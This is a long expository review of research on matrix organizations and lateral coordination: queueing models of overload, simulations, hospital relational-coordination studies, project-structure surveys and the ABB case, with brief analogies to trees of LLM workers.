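Galbraith gave no formula for the point at which a hierarchy becomes overloaded. *Optimal information transmission in organizations* (Arenas, Cabrales and colleagues, 2008) derives one for a network of n specialists. New problems reach each specialist at a rate ρ, and only one specialist can solve each problem. Specialists know what their direct contacts can solve, but nothing about anyone else. If none of a specialist's contacts can solve a problem, the specialist passes it to one of them anyway, and that contact follows the same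 rule.

Each person can process one problem per unit of time on average. The load on person i is

αᵢ = ρβᵢ / (n − 1)

where βᵢ measures how much of the traffic between all pairs of people passes through that person. If α is greater than 1 for anybody, that person's queue grows without limit and the organization collapses. The highest rate of new problems it can survive is therefore (n − 1)/β*, where β* belongs to the busiest person.

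Queues also form below this limit, because problems arrive irregularly. The average number of problems waiting for a person or being worked on is α/(1 − α), which is one for someone busy half the time and nine for someone busy 90 per cent of the time. Reducing a superior's load to just below her limit therefore prevents collapse but leaves long delays. In the invented firm, the liaison between design and fabrication reduced the director's load to about 4.5 cases out of a possible five. By this formula she would still have ten cases on her desk on average, and each would take more than two rounds.

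For a fixed number of links, the best network depends on how fast problems arrive. In a star, where everyone is connected to one central person, any problem reaches its solver in at most two steps. But a backlog builds up once problems arrive faster than the central person can pass them on. A network with evenly spread links has longer paths but no such bottleneck. Arenas and colleagues searched by computer for the best networks of 32 people with 64, 96, 128 or 160 links. As the arrival rate rose, the best design switched abruptly from a star to an even network, and no intermediate design was best at any rate.

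Dodds and colleagues, by contrast, found a mixture of local and distant links best. Their model keeps the hierarchy and adds links to it, while the computer search by Arenas and colleagues was free to place every link. In that search, someone without the right contact chose the next person at random, whereas people in Dodds and colleagues' model knew roughly where the recipient was. Preliminary results from Arenas and colleagues suggest that the best network becomes less centralized when people also know about their contacts' contacts. The value of a cross-link thus depends on whether people know when to use it, which workers in a tree do not know at the start.

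### When a matrix is the cheapest structure

The network models include the number of links and messages but not managers' salaries. Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, two finance professors, included the cost of managers in a 2002 paper also called *Organization Design*. In their model, a manager can spot and coordinate interactions only within one area of expertise. Only the chief executive can coordinate interactions across the whole company, and doing so takes time away from other work.

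Kellogg Insight's *When Should a Firm Decentralize?* (2008) explains the model with a company that designs and markets chocolate and vanilla ice cream. The company has four projects, so six pairs of projects might need coordination. A divisional hierarchy has one manager for chocolate and one for vanilla, who cover the two pairs that share a flavour. A functional hierarchy has one manager for design and one for marketing, who cover the two pairs that share a function. A matrix has all four managers, who together cover four pairs. The chief executive still has to coordinate the other two pairs, which are chocolate design with vanilla marketing and vanilla design with chocolate marketing.

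The second pair of managers must save more than it costs. Suppose a design manager costs $100,000 a year, and coordinating the two design projects would be worth $300,000 if they affected each other. If the chief executive would otherwise miss the interaction, the manager is worth hiring when the probability of an interaction is above one third. A matrix is therefore attractive when interactions are likely both within products and within functions, and middle managers cost little compared with what they save.

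Harris and Raviv also use the model to predict how firms change as they grow. A young firm is likely to have a flat structure in which the chief executive coordinates the projects. As the firm grows, her time becomes more valuable. If middle managers are cheap, the firm adopts a matrix, and later keeps only the managers who handle the most likely interactions. If managers are expensive, the firm stays flat and the chief executive coordinates less. The matrix can therefore be a stage in a firm's growth, whereas Galbraith lists it as the last and most elaborate device.

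Since LLM calls are cheap, the same reasoning would favour giving some workers in a tree a second parent. But the model leaves out a major drawback of having two bosses, which is that they may disagree. Raviv told Kellogg Insight that accounting for managers' own motives, such as empire building, would complicate the model, and that the work was too immature to use in advising a company.

### Galbraith's exceptions in a simulation

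Researchers at Stanford programmed Galbraith's theory in more detail, at the level of individual employees. *The "Virtual Design Team"* (Jin, Levitt and colleagues, 1994) describes their simulation of engineering projects. The user enters the tasks and their required order, the staff and their skills, and who reports to whom. The program then predicts how long the project will take, what it will cost and how much coordination people will neglect.

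Everything that needs a person's attention goes into a simulated in-tray. Managers pick the next item by priority half the time, and otherwise take one that has waited a long time, the one on top, or one at random. When someone finishes a piece of work, a random draw determines whether it has failed. Failure is more likely if the task is complex or the person lacks the right skills. A failure creates an exception, which goes to a manager, who can have the work redone, have it corrected, or ignore the failure. If no answer comes in time, the subordinate ignores the failure and moves on, which the researchers call "delegation by default".

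The program also represents lateral relations as "coordinates-with" links, along which people exchange information. These exchanges take time, and so does reading messages that turn out to be irrelevant. People can skip an exchange when they are busy, but this lowers the quality of coordination. In the simulation, unlike in the network models, people must therefore divide their attention between lateral relations and other work.

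One test simulated the design of an offshore oil module. Referring more decisions to senior managers lengthened the simulated project by 4 per cent, while the real project manager expected 17 per cent. Jin and colleagues accept this as the right order of magnitude, but the figures differ by a factor of about four, and the 17 per cent is a manager's opinion rather than a measured result.

Levitt and Kunz (2002), in *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, describe a more impressive later test at a company that was adapting a navy missile to launch a commercial satellite. Earlier versions had taken five to seven years, but this one had to be ready in one. Three months into the project, the researchers simulated two of its teams. They predicted that the engineers working with a new outside supplier of cable harnesses would at times fall more than 50 working days behind,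 which would delay the launch by about four months and put the quality of the cables at risk. The company made no changes. The launch was four months late, within days of the predicted date, and the vehicle went out of control and had to be destroyed. After analyzing the failure, the company blamed a cable harness routed too close to a heat source.

This is a single case, reported by the people who built the software. But they made the prediction in advance, and both the delay and the faulty part matched it. The overloaded engineers worked much like a liaison, carrying communication between the company and its supplier. The researchers advised enlarging the group from three engineers to five and using more skilled people. They didn't propose another link, because the existing one had too few staff to handle its traffic.

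The simulation can't show whether settling exceptions laterally would have worked better than referring them upward, because managers still made the decisions about exceptions, although colleagues could exchange information. *Modeling 21st Century Project Teams* (Palazzolo, Ghate and colleagues, 2002) identifies this as a key limitation of SimVision, a program from the same line of research. It describes a combined model in which people can take an exception to a knowledgeable colleague or a database. If the colleague is busy or poorly informed, the answer comes late or is bad, and people may go elsewhere next time. This model would test Galbraith's claim more directly, but the paper gives no results on performance.

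### What the models leave out

In the network models, messages have a destination but no content, and a problem counts as solved once it reaches the right specialist. The models leave out misunderstandings and questions about what a word like "fill" means, so they cover what Daft and Lengel call uncertainty but not equivocality. The Virtual Design Team doesn't represent content either, only the time that work and communication take.

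They also largely leave out errors in what people tell each other. In the Virtual Design Team, work fails by chance and ignored failures lower the quality score, but false information never spreads from one person to another. Cross-links could make such errors worse. If one worker in a tree misreads a source and tells workers in two other branches, their parents may take the agreement between branches as confirmation.

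Most of the models assume that everyone has the same goals. *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* describes the actors in the first two versions of the Virtual Design Team as having "perfectly congruent goals". *The Virtual Team Alliance (VTA)* later extended the simulation to professionals whose goals may conflict.

None of the models includes the time a superior spends checking what people settle among themselves. In the invented firm, the liaison between design and fabrication takes over 4.5 of the director's cases per round and leaves her with 4.5. If checking one of the liaison's cases takes her as long as deciding it, she reaches her limit of five after checking about a tenth of them. If a check takes a fifth as long, she can check about half. So when a superior remains responsible for the results, whether lateral relations reduce her total load depends on how long checking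 takes compared with deciding. The same is true for an inspector in factored cognition.

Evidence from real firms gives the network models little support so far. *Assembly in populations of social networks* (2018) summarizes work by Jacobs and Watts (a co-author of the 2003 model) on more than two billion emails from 65 US firms with 2,000 to 200,000 employees. They found effectively no meaningful relationship between a firm's communication network and its performance. This result could still fit Galbraith's theory if each firm already has the network its tasks require, because no one type of network would then go with better performance. In that case, firms in different industries should have different networks, but Jacobs and Watts found no meaningful relationship with industry either. However, industry may be a poor guide to task uncertainty, and email records show who wrote to whom but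 not who settled an exception.

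## Surveys that compare lateral relations across organizations

According to Galbraith's theory, organizations with more uncertain work have more lateral relations, and a firm with fewer or more of them than its task needs should perform worse. Surveys can examine both claims. Jacobs and Watts found little sign of either in the two billion emails they studied, but an email record doesn't show whose job it is to connect two departments. Other researchers have counted such jobs, or asked people how they coordinate their work and who has influence over it.

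Galbraith illustrates the first claim with figures from *Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967), a study of American companies in the chemical, food and packaging industries. His 1974 article compares one firm from each. Integrators, who coordinate several departments without commanding them, made up 22 per cent of managers in a successful plastics firm, 17 per cent in a food firm and none in a container firm. Work was least predictable in plastics and most predictable in containers, so the firms with less predictable work had a larger share of integrators, as the theory predicts.

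With only three firms, the predicted order would appear one time in six even if the number of integrators had nothing to do with uncertainty. The industries also differ in ways besides uncertainty. For example, a container firm with thin profits might not be able to afford integrators even if it needed them. And with only one firm per industry, the comparison can't show whether a plastics firm with fewer integrators would have done worse, so it doesn't test the second claim.

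### What a test of the match needs

Suppose a researcher surveys twenty pump makers. Ten make the same pumps every year, while the other ten keep changing their designs. In each group, half the firms have a liaison between design and fabrication. The researcher records the share of orders that each firm delivers on time, and the averages (invented for this example) are:

| | No liaison | Liaison |
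|---|---|---|
| Stable designs | 90% | 88% |
| Changing designs | 60% | 75% |

A liaison adds 15 points where designs change and subtracts 2 where they don't. Statisticians call it an interaction when one factor's effect depends on another. Testing the second claim, which is about an interaction, requires performance figures for all four kinds of firm, while testing the first only requires counting how many firms of each type have liaisons.

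Now suppose that all twenty firms have matched structure to task, so every firm with changing designs has a liaison and no firm with stable designs has one. The survey would fully support the first claim. Any firm that dropped its liaison would fall to 60 per cent of deliveries on time, but the survey includes no such firm. The researcher can only compare 90 per cent on time without a liaison to 75 per cent with one, and might wrongly conclude that liaisons cause late deliveries. Researchers can therefore learn less from a survey about the benefit of matching structure to task when managers are better at it.

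A survey taken at one time also can't show what came first. A firm may do well because it has integrators, or it may hire them because it is already doing well and has the money. A firm in trouble may appoint a liaison because two departments have stopped talking to each other. This problem is less serious for the first claim, since appointing a liaison is unlikely to make customers less predictable. Still, a firm that coordinates well may take on harder products.

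### Communication within work units

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing work units in a single organization, where everyone has the same top managers and broadly the same rules. In *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974) proposed that a unit's structure depends on how difficult its tasks are and how much they vary. From this they derived three basic kinds of unit, which they called systematized, service and group. In 1976, they and Koenig published a survey of work units in an employment agency. According to Daft and Lengel, the three researchers found that communication within departments increased as people depended more on each other.

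Daft and Lengel also list five studies published between 1978 and 1981 that link more varied tasks to more information processing within work units. Together, these studies provide reasonable support for Galbraith's basic proposition that uncertain work requires people to exchange more information while they do it.

But the first claim is about lateral relations, and more communication doesn't have to be lateral. In the pump factory, settling the cracked-bracket question took ten hand-overs, when one conversation might have been enough. A factory without lateral relations could therefore have the most communication, because every exception goes up and down the hierarchy. A survey has to count upward and sideways communication separately, and check whether people refer fewer cases upward once they have lateral relations or simply communicate more in every direction.

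### Liaisons, meetings and routines in hospitals

Hospitals provide the closest thing to a test of the second claim. A patient having a knee replaced depends on surgeons, nurses, physiotherapists and others, and a delay by any of them can keep the patient in bed longer. The management researcher Jody Hoffer Gittell developed a measure of how well such people work together, called relational coordination. People in each occupation report how frequent, timely and accurate their communication with the others is and whether they use it to solve problems. They also report whether they and the others share goals, know how their tasks fit together and respect each other's work.

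Gittell, Fairfield and Bierbaum (2000) surveyed 338 care providers and 878 hip and knee replacement patients at nine hospitals in Boston, New York and Dallas. Where relational coordination was stronger, patients reported better care and less pain after the operation, and they went home sooner. The reported reduction in length of stay is 54 per cent, but this figure means little without knowing how big a difference in coordination it refers to.

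Gittell and colleagues argued from their results that hospitals should adopt formal practices that strengthen communication, but the results concern the communication itself, and a hospital might communicate well without any special practices. Gittell addressed this in her 2002 paper *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups*, which looks at three practices in patient care. The first is the use of boundary spanners, people whose job is to coordinate the work of others, including those in what Galbraith called liaison and integrating roles. The other two are routines, such as a written plan of who does what on each day of a patient's stay, and team meetings.

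She found that all three practices affected performance through relational coordination. For example, appointing a boundary spanner helps patients because staff communicate better, not because the boundary spanner does some of the staff's work. To test the second claim, she also checked whether the practices' effects depended on uncertainty. Boundary spanners and meetings were more effective when uncertainty was higher, as Galbraith's theory predicts.

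But routines also helped more when patients were less predictable. Gittell points out that this contradicts organization design theory, which treats routines as a substitute for talking to people and so implies that they should become less useful as uncertainty rises. If every practice helps more under uncertainty, the reason may be that uncertain work goes wrong more often, so better coordination has more to correct, and not that particular practices suit particular levels of uncertainty. The finding still supports adding lateral relations when work is uncertain, but it gives no reason to cut back on rules.

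*Revisiting Relational Coordination*, a later systematic review by Bolton, Logan and Gittell (2021), suggests that routines might help because a shared protocol lets people see how their tasks depend on each other. For example, a physiotherapist who knows from the plan that the discharge nurse is waiting for her assessment also knows whom to tell if the patient is too ill to be assessed, even though the plan doesn't cover the illness. A worker in a tree could get similar help from a short plan that lists which other pieces depend on its answer.

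The review covers 233 studies published between 1991 and 2019, in settings from airlines and banks to schools and surgical wards. Bolton and colleagues searched Google Scholar and included dissertations and conference papers, partly to find results that never reached a journal. They then counted how many findings agreed with the theory of relational coordination:

| Practice | Findings | Share that agreed with the theory |
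|---|---|---|
| Boundary spanners | 14 | 71% |
| Shared meetings | 25 | 92% |
| Shared protocols and routines | 22 | 82% |
| Shared information systems | 18 | 89% |

These figures show how often a practice was associated with stronger relational coordination, not how often it improved performance. They also weight small and large studies equally and don't show the size of any effect. Still, boundary spanners, the practice closest to Galbraith's liaison role, have the lowest share of the eleven practices in the review.

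Results for boundary spanners are mixed. In Gittell's early research on flight departures, airlines with operations agents, who connected the groups that prepare a plane for take-off, had stronger relational coordination. Derrington (2012) found no link between having a boundary spanner and how well hospitals coordinated with agencies helping newborns affected by drugs. Flieger (2013) found that primary care clinics with a care coordinator had weaker relational coordination among their staff.

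Bolton and colleagues suggest that a boundary spanner can't do much where relationships are already poor, and they cite a study in which the role worked better in places that already coordinated well. But the problem with the pump makers could also explain Flieger's result, since the clinics that appoint a care coordinator may be the ones whose staff had the most trouble coordinating.

Following the same organizations over time would help separate these explanations. Di Capua and colleagues (2017) studied a newly created boundary-spanner role and found no overall increase in relational coordination, though physicians reported an improvement. Gebo and Bond (2020) followed a group of organizations working to reduce youth violence and found that a stronger boundary-spanner role went with a lasting increase in relational coordination. So the little evidence available over time is also mixed.

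Another possibility is that boundary spanners have too much to do. Brandeis University's *Boundary Spanner Role* cites a 2009 book by Gittell for the expectation that they are more effective when they handle fewer products or processes. This is a prediction, not a finding, but it agrees with the arithmetic of the invented firm, where a liaison was useful only if he had time for the cases he took from the director.

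The review also counts findings about whether relational coordination leads to better results. The theory agreed with 80 per cent of 222 findings about quality of service and 68 per cent of 31 findings about efficiency. Among the exceptions, Bond and Gittell (2010) studied several cities and found that offenders were more likely to commit new crimes where the agencies dealing with them coordinated better. Lin (2010) found that better coordination went with longer hospital stays when nurses had heavy workloads. Lin's result is at least consistent with the idea that people with no time to spare neglect other work to maintain lateral relations.

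### The balance between two bosses

Supporters of the matrix structure have argued that a person's two managers need equal power, since people will otherwise listen only to the stronger one. Katz and Allen (1981) tested this in *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*. They gave questionnaires to engineers and scientists in ten organizations: two government laboratories, three non-profit firms and five companies. More than 2,000 people on 201 projects replied, with response rates between 82 and 96 per cent. The analysis covers the 104 projects in which at least a quarter of the members reported formally to both a project manager and a functional manager.

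Members rated the influence of their two managers from 1, if the project manager dominated, to 7, if the functional manager did. Katz and Allen called a project balanced if its average was between 3.5 and 4.5. To measure performance, they asked senior managers to rate on a five-point scale how each project they knew was doing compared with expectations. On average, four or five managers rated each project independently, and their ratings mostly agreed.

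| Area of influence | Who usually had more influence | Where performance was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the work | Project manager, in over half of projects | Balanced, but not quite statistically significant |
| Pay and promotion | Functional manager, in almost 80% | Balanced |
| Who joins the project | Functional manager, by a smaller margin | No clear difference |
| These three combined | Functional manager in 44%, balanced in 36%, project manager in 20% | Balanced |
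| The wider organization | Evenly split, with only 13% balanced | Project manager stronger |

In many of these projects, one manager dominated most areas of influence, so the matrix existed mainly on paper. Katz and Allen point out that appearances alone can cause this. If two managers decide together on an engineer's raise but only the department head tells her about it, she will conclude that only the department head matters.

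Projects performed better when the project manager and functional manager had balanced influence within the project, as Katz and Allen had expected. But projects performed worst when the two managers' influence in the wider organization was balanced. They performed best when the project manager had more influence there, and those where the functional manager had more fell in between. Katz and Allen suggest that engineers can cope with disagreements about their work if they know which manager has more influence outside the project.

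Katz and Allen had complete answers for 66 to 92 projects, depending on the question, so the 13 per cent that were balanced amount to only about nine to twelve projects. A few troubled projects could have put this group last.

Katz and Allen also worried that cause and effect might be reversed, because running a successful project could make a project manager influential. They reasoned that a manager would need at least two years to build such a reputation, so they looked separately at projects whose managers had been there for less time. The pattern was the same, with average ratings of 3.56 where the project manager was stronger, 3.22 where the functional manager was, and 3.07 where they were balanced.

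This check is sensible but inconclusive. A new project manager may already have a reputation from earlier projects, which could bring better engineers and more money to the next one. Senior managers also rated the projects, and a well-connected project manager would know them. They may have thought more highly of that manager's project whatever its results. The statistical evidence also looks weaker than the paper suggests. The printed test statistic (F = 2.61 with 60 degrees of freedom) would normally give a p-value of about 0.08 for a comparison of three groups, but the paper reports it as below 0.05, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

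Katz and Allen did not report how uncertain each project's task was, and they left out the 97 projects with little or no matrix. Their results therefore concern how to run an existing matrix, and don't show whether uncertain projects need one. Their explanation also depends partly on career ambition, since they say engineers want to be on the "winning team". Language models in a tree have no such ambition, but a worker that received conflicting instructions from two parents would still need to know which parent to follow.

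### Matrices compared with other project structures

Larson and Gobeli (1988), in *Organizing for Product Development Projects*, compared 540 development projects on cost, schedule and technical performance, a comparison that Katz and Allen left out. The projects came from a wide range of industries. Teaching slides from Esa Unggul University in Indonesia, *Project Organization Forms and Project Performance* (2020), list aerospace, pharmaceuticals, software, petrochemicals and household goods among them.

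They divided the projects into five types. At one end, functional departments each handle their own part of a project, and at the other, a project team has its own full-time staff. Three kinds of matrix lie between these, and Larson's textbook with Gray, *Project Management* (2021), describes them in more detail. In a functional or weak matrix, the project manager draws up schedules and chases progress, but the department heads make most of the decisions. In a balanced matrix, the project manager decides what needs doing and by when, while the department heads decide who will do it and how. In a project or strong matrix, the project manager has the final say on major decisions and controls when specialists work on the project.

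Larson and Gobeli found little support for the functional organization or the functional matrix. The balanced matrix and the project matrix compared well with project teams on all three measures. This finding contradicted Peters and Waterman, popular management writers who had concluded that teams were better than matrices for developing new products. Managers also recommended the project matrix more strongly than the project team, though their recommendations are opinions rather than measures of performance.

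A later paper, *Significance of project management structure on development success* (1989), covered 546 projects and took account of other things that affect success. The functional organization and the functional matrix still did worse than the balanced matrix, the project matrix and the project team. The project matrix was better than the balanced matrix at meeting schedules and better than the project team at controlling costs.

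The comparison with project teams is useful because a team with its own staff is a self-contained task, one of Galbraith's alternatives to lateral relations. The difference in cost fits the loss of specialization he expected, since two teams may each pay for an expert whom two projects in a matrix could have shared. Slower decisions in a matrix could plausibly explain the difference in schedule. According to Larson and Gray, needing several groups to agree can delay decisions, especially in a balanced matrix.

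The poor results for the functional matrix are harder to reconcile with Galbraith's list of devices. A project manager who draws up schedules but has little authority is closer to Galbraith's integrating role than to his matrix. Larson and Gobeli's results suggest that the expertise and persuasion integrators rely on often aren't enough in development work. However, firms may also assign managers with little authority to projects they don't care much about, and those projects could do badly for lack of money or attention, whatever their structure.

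These studies also can't show that the best structure depends on the task. Their main results rank the five structures across all the projects, but Galbraith's second claim is that the ranking should change with uncertainty. Most development projects are probably quite uncertain, so he would expect the good results for stronger matrices. To show that structure needs to match the task, the studies would also need predictable projects in which a stronger matrix didn't help or did harm.

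Later research has questioned whether the five types are the right ones to compare. Lechler and Dvir (2010), in *An alternative taxonomy of project management structures*, write that earlier studies had not provided significant evidence of the widely assumed link between structure and success. This judgment is harsher than Larson and Gobeli's results would suggest. Lechler and Dvir attribute the lack of evidence to the way researchers define structure. Most researchers start with a list of types and assign each project to one. Two projects can then both be "balanced matrices" although their managers have very different powers, much as in Katz and Allen's paper matrices.

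Lechler and Dvir instead used cluster analysis, which groups cases by similarity, on two samples totalling more than 600 projects in the United States and Germany. They found five types that differ in who manages the project. Some types had a coordinator and others had a more independent manager, and in some types of each kind a superior supervised that person. Using these types, they found strong support for a link between structure and success. But deriving groups from the data gives researchers more freedom to find a pattern than defining the groups in advance, so the new types need testing on projects that were not used to create them.

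## Records and case reports of matrix organizations

Researchers have followed groups of hospitals over several years, and managers and consultants have described what happened in particular companies. Unlike surveys such as Larson and Gobeli's, these studies and accounts can show how an organization came to have a matrix, how long it kept it and why it gave it up.

### Hospitals over time

A hospital matrix groups staff both by profession and by the kind of patient they treat. A physiotherapist might report to both the head of physiotherapy and the doctor who runs the surgical unit. *Allied health in the matrix* describes a 642-bed hospital in regional New South Wales that introduced such a structure in 1992, with six patient care departments under doctors. Allied health staff, who include physiotherapists, resisted because they foresaw trouble in running it. The administrators went ahead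 and said they could manage any problems.

Lawton Burns's 1989 paper *Matrix management in hospitals* examined how long such programs last. Kolodny had asserted ten years earlier that the matrix is a transitional form, but Burns found no evidence of this. Bland's *Is the matrix organization here to stay?* quotes Burns's main figure, that 80 per cent of the programs operating in 1972 were still operating in 1978. About 3.7 per cent of the remaining programs therefore closed each year, and at that rate it would take more than 18 years for half of them to close.

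Bland, a director of a firm that sells matrix training, treats the figure as proof that the matrix is here to stay. But a hospital may keep a program that works badly because ending it would mean another reorganization. *The Adoption of Innovations by Provider Organizations in Health Care* (Rye and Kimberly, 2007), a review of 55 studies, notes that many things stop organizations from dropping an innovation they have invested in, though few researchers have studied this. The 80 per cent figure also excludes programs that opened and closed before 1972, or between 1972 and 1978, so it may overstate how long a new matrix lasts.

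Galbraith's theory also predicts that organizations adopt a matrix only after the simpler lateral devices have proved insufficient. Survival rates can't test this, because a program that was running in both years could have grown out of a liaison role, or a new administrator could have set up the whole matrix at once. To test it, researchers need to know which devices each hospital had in each year. The prediction would fail if many hospitals gave people two bosses without first trying liaisons, task forces or teams.

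Burns and Wholey (1993), in *Adoption and abandonment of matrix management programs*, considered two explanations for why hospitals adopt a matrix. One is Galbraith's, that hospitals need it to coordinate their work and process information. The other, from research on networks of organizations, is that hospitals copy each other or do what their professional contacts expect of them.

Burns and Wholey studied a group of hospitals using multivariate analysis, which estimates the influence of each factor while allowing for the others. Hospitals with more diverse tasks were more likely to adopt a matrix, as Galbraith would expect. If only coordination mattered, two hospitals with the same mix of patients and specialties would be equally likely to adopt one, even if only one director often met colleagues from hospitals that had a matrix. Imitation would make that director's hospital more likely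 to adopt. Burns and Wholey found that adoption also depended on a hospital's position in the network of hospitals, on how information spread through that network and on how many others had already adopted.

So Galbraith's explanation is partly right, at least for hospitals. Task diversity isn't quite the same as task uncertainty, but he counts a wider range of products as a source of overload. Copying can also be reasonable, since a hospital that sees a matrix working at a nearby hospital learns something about whether one might work for it too. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argues that processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside others that spread inefficient ones. Adoption figures alone can't distinguish between these processes.

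Imitation could help to test the theory. The invented survey of pump makers had trouble testing it because every firm had matched its structure to its task. Hospitals that copied a matrix without needing one would be mismatched, and if Galbraith is right, they should do worse or drop the matrix sooner than hospitals that needed one. An overall survival rate can't show whether they did, because it combines both groups.

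The network influences had little effect on decisions to abandon a program. One plausible reason is that a hospital that has run a matrix for five years can judge it from its own experience and doesn't have to rely on what others report, as a hospital without one does.

### Complaints from companies

In 1979 Tom Peters, then a consultant, wrote one of the best-known attacks on the matrix, *Beyond the matrix organization*, in McKinsey Quarterly. (Larson and Gobeli contradicted his later conclusions about project teams.) The article opens with a consumer-goods company whose managers could not agree whether to close a factory in Livorno. The chief executive had just read about matrix organizations and decided that one would force his managers to talk to each other across products, countries and functions.

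Three years later, big decisions took longer, and he was constantly settling disputes between the heads of the different lines. Managers spent more time in meetings or on planes. By his estimate, the volume of detailed analysis had nearly doubled, and much of it served to catch colleagues out on trivial points. Product managers and production blamed each other. New products reached the market late because engineering would not release them.

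Peters also quotes a product manager in Groningen at Philips, the Dutch electronics company. This manager's unit had no responsibility for sales. Other people shared responsibility for profits but felt no need to sell the product tomorrow. The manager called the matrix "too slow" for a market full of low-cost competitors.

Supporters of the matrix described similar faults. Stanley Davis and Paul Lawrence, a co-author of *Organization and environment*, published a list in 1978. It includes power struggles; "groupitis", the belief that a group has to make every decision; and "navel-gazing", becoming so absorbed in internal relations that people neglect customers and competitors. Their list is more credible than a critic's would be because they had no reason to exaggerate these problems.

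Peters's account of how companies reached the matrix partly fits Galbraith's sequence. Many first set up project teams, impressed by the Polaris missile and the moon landings, and the number of teams and task forces often doubled or tripled within a few years. The teams got in each other's way and blocked the established lines of authority, so some companies adopted a matrix to restore order. These companies did move from simpler devices to a more elaborate one, but they did so because the simpler ones had multiplied out of control, which isn't quite Galbraith's reason. The consumer-goods company seems to have gone straight to the matrix because its chief executive had read about it.

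Galbraith and Peters both draw on Simon but disagree about how a matrix affects an overloaded manager. Galbraith says it moves decisions down to people who have the information. Peters argues that it multiplies the signals each manager has to respond to and eventually "overloads the circuits". The invented firm from the earlier models can show when each is right. Its director receives about 9.1 exceptions per round and can settle five.

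Suppose the firm gives all 100 employees a second boss, and each employee's two bosses first try to settle exceptions themselves. If they settle half of the ten exceptions per round, five reach the director. But the two bosses can also disagree about what an employee should do first. If that happens to each employee once in ten rounds, it adds ten disputes per round. If the bosses settle half of these too, the director gets ten cases in total, which is more than she had before the matrix. If they settle 80 per cent of all cases, she gets four. A matrix therefore relieves top management only if the two bosses can usually agree, and in the consumer-goods company they evidently couldn't.

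Peters himself concedes that there was "little systematic empirical evidence" on whether the matrix works.

### ABB's retreat

ABB, a Swiss-based engineering group dating from 1988, is a useful case because its own announcements record part of its history. By the late 1990s it had two lines of managers, one organized by business and the other by country, with regional managers for Europe, the Americas and Asia above the country managers. In such a structure, the head of a Norwegian motor factory would answer to both the country manager for Norway and the worldwide head of motors.

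ABB made its first cut in August 1998, when it dissolved the three regional organizations, which had around 100 mostly managerial posts, and divided its four business segments into seven (ABB, 1998). The chief executive, Göran Lindahl, wanted "greater speed and efficiency". The country organizations stayed, so ABB removed a layer of managers but kept the second reporting line.

Twenty years later, the group went much further. ABB's *Shaping a leader focused in digital industries*, published in December 2018, announced the end of its "legacy matrix structure" from April 2019. Four businesses would each run their own products, functions, research and territories, and ABB would remove the country and regional structures. The regional layer must therefore have returned after 1998. ABB's *Strategy update* described a staged change, to be completed by mid-2020.

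ABB wanted clearer responsibilities, faster decisions and closer contact with customers, much the same things that the managers in Peters's examples lacked. For a one-off cost of about $500 million, it expected to save $500 million a year, or about 1.7 per cent of the remaining group's revenue of some $29 billion.

In Galbraith's terms, ABB replaced lateral relations with self-contained tasks, while keeping a shared digital platform and some core technologies at the center. Galbraith expects managers to use whichever response costs least at the time, so his theory can accommodate both ABB's adoption of the matrix and its retreat from it, and neither gives the theory much support.

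It is also hard to tell how much the matrix was to blame. On the same day, ABB announced the sale of its power grids business to Hitachi, in a deal that valued the business at $11 billion. A company with fewer kinds of business has less to coordinate, so ABB might have needed the matrix less even if the matrix had worked well. Companies also naturally present reorganizations as improvements in press releases for investors, and ABB gave no figures for how long decisions took under the old structure. ABB had kept managers for businesses and for countries for at least two decades while remaining one of the largest engineering groups in the world, so "failure" seems too strong.

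### The chart and the processes behind it

Defenders of the matrix say that many companies drew the new reporting lines and changed little else. Christopher Bartlett and Sumantra Ghoshal argued this in a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Matrix Management: Not a Structure, a Frame of Mind*. Aguren, in a thesis about two companies, summarizes their argument that designers attend to an organization's anatomy, its formal structure, and neglect its physiology, the relationships and processes through which information and decisions flow. Galbraith's later work supports this defence. He and his colleagues wrote in 2002 that personal networks are the foundation of all lateral work. If so, adding a second reporting line is not enough when the people it connects don't know each other.

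Martin (1981), a management consultant, reports in *Shifting gears to matrix* that many companies made people answer to two managers but left pay and appraisal with the department head, so people worked for the manager who could reward them. He says that a full matrix takes at least two years to break even and brings adequate returns only after the third year. He therefore thinks people need to stay in their jobs for four to five years, and he blames high turnover for the "dismal failure" of the matrix in several government agencies. His example of a success is the avionics division of Canadian Marconi, which began its matrix in 1968 and was winning work easily ten years later.

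Whether this defence can be tested depends on how people define a matrix. Roffey Park Institute's *Living in a Matrix* (2015) adopts a definition by Ford and Randolph that includes several lines of command and the support mechanisms, culture and behaviour that go with them. On this definition, a company that changed only its chart never had a matrix, so it can't be an example of one failing. The defence is then true by definition and doesn't help predict what would happen to the next company that tries a matrix.

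A better version would list the supporting processes in advance. For example, researchers could record whether both bosses take part in appraisals, whether managers have worked in more than one department and whether people stay long enough to learn the system. They could then compare the performance of four groups of companies, with and without a matrix and with and without these processes. The companies without a matrix are essential because if joint appraisals and job rotation help just as much in an ordinary hierarchy, the two reporting lines add nothing. Katz and Allen found that projects did better when the two managers had balanced influence over pay and promotion, which gives the defence some support, but every project in that analysis had a matrix of some kind.

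Lawrence suggested that a formal matrix works best in companies where people already worked that way informally. Peters replied that this leaves out how those companies learned to cope in the first place. If Lawrence is right, adopting a matrix mostly formalizes lateral relations that people had already built, and companies that adopt one to create cooperation are the least likely to benefit. Researchers could test Lawrence's suggestion by measuring lateral contacts before a reorganization.

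Even if the defence is right, the conditions may be hard to meet. In *Lost in the matrix organization*, a survey by the consultancy Vantage Partners, only 11 per cent of respondents from highly matrixed organizations called the goals and incentives of their units "completely aligned".

### How cases reach print

Consultants mostly see companies in trouble. Suppose 100 companies adopt a matrix and 20 of them do badly. If half of those 20 call in a consultant, and one in twenty of the other 80 does, the consultant will see ten companies that did badly and four that did well. Companies that did badly will make up 71 per cent of the consultant's cases, although they are only 20 per cent of the companies that adopted a matrix.

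Successes are published for different reasons. *Making matrix management work* (Hamburger, 1985) describes how one company, Dorr-Oliver, found a way to use the matrix, a structure many project professionals considered ineffective. A journal for project managers has more reason to publish an account like that than one about a matrix that made no difference. Cases in which little changed are therefore probably published least often, even if they are the most common.

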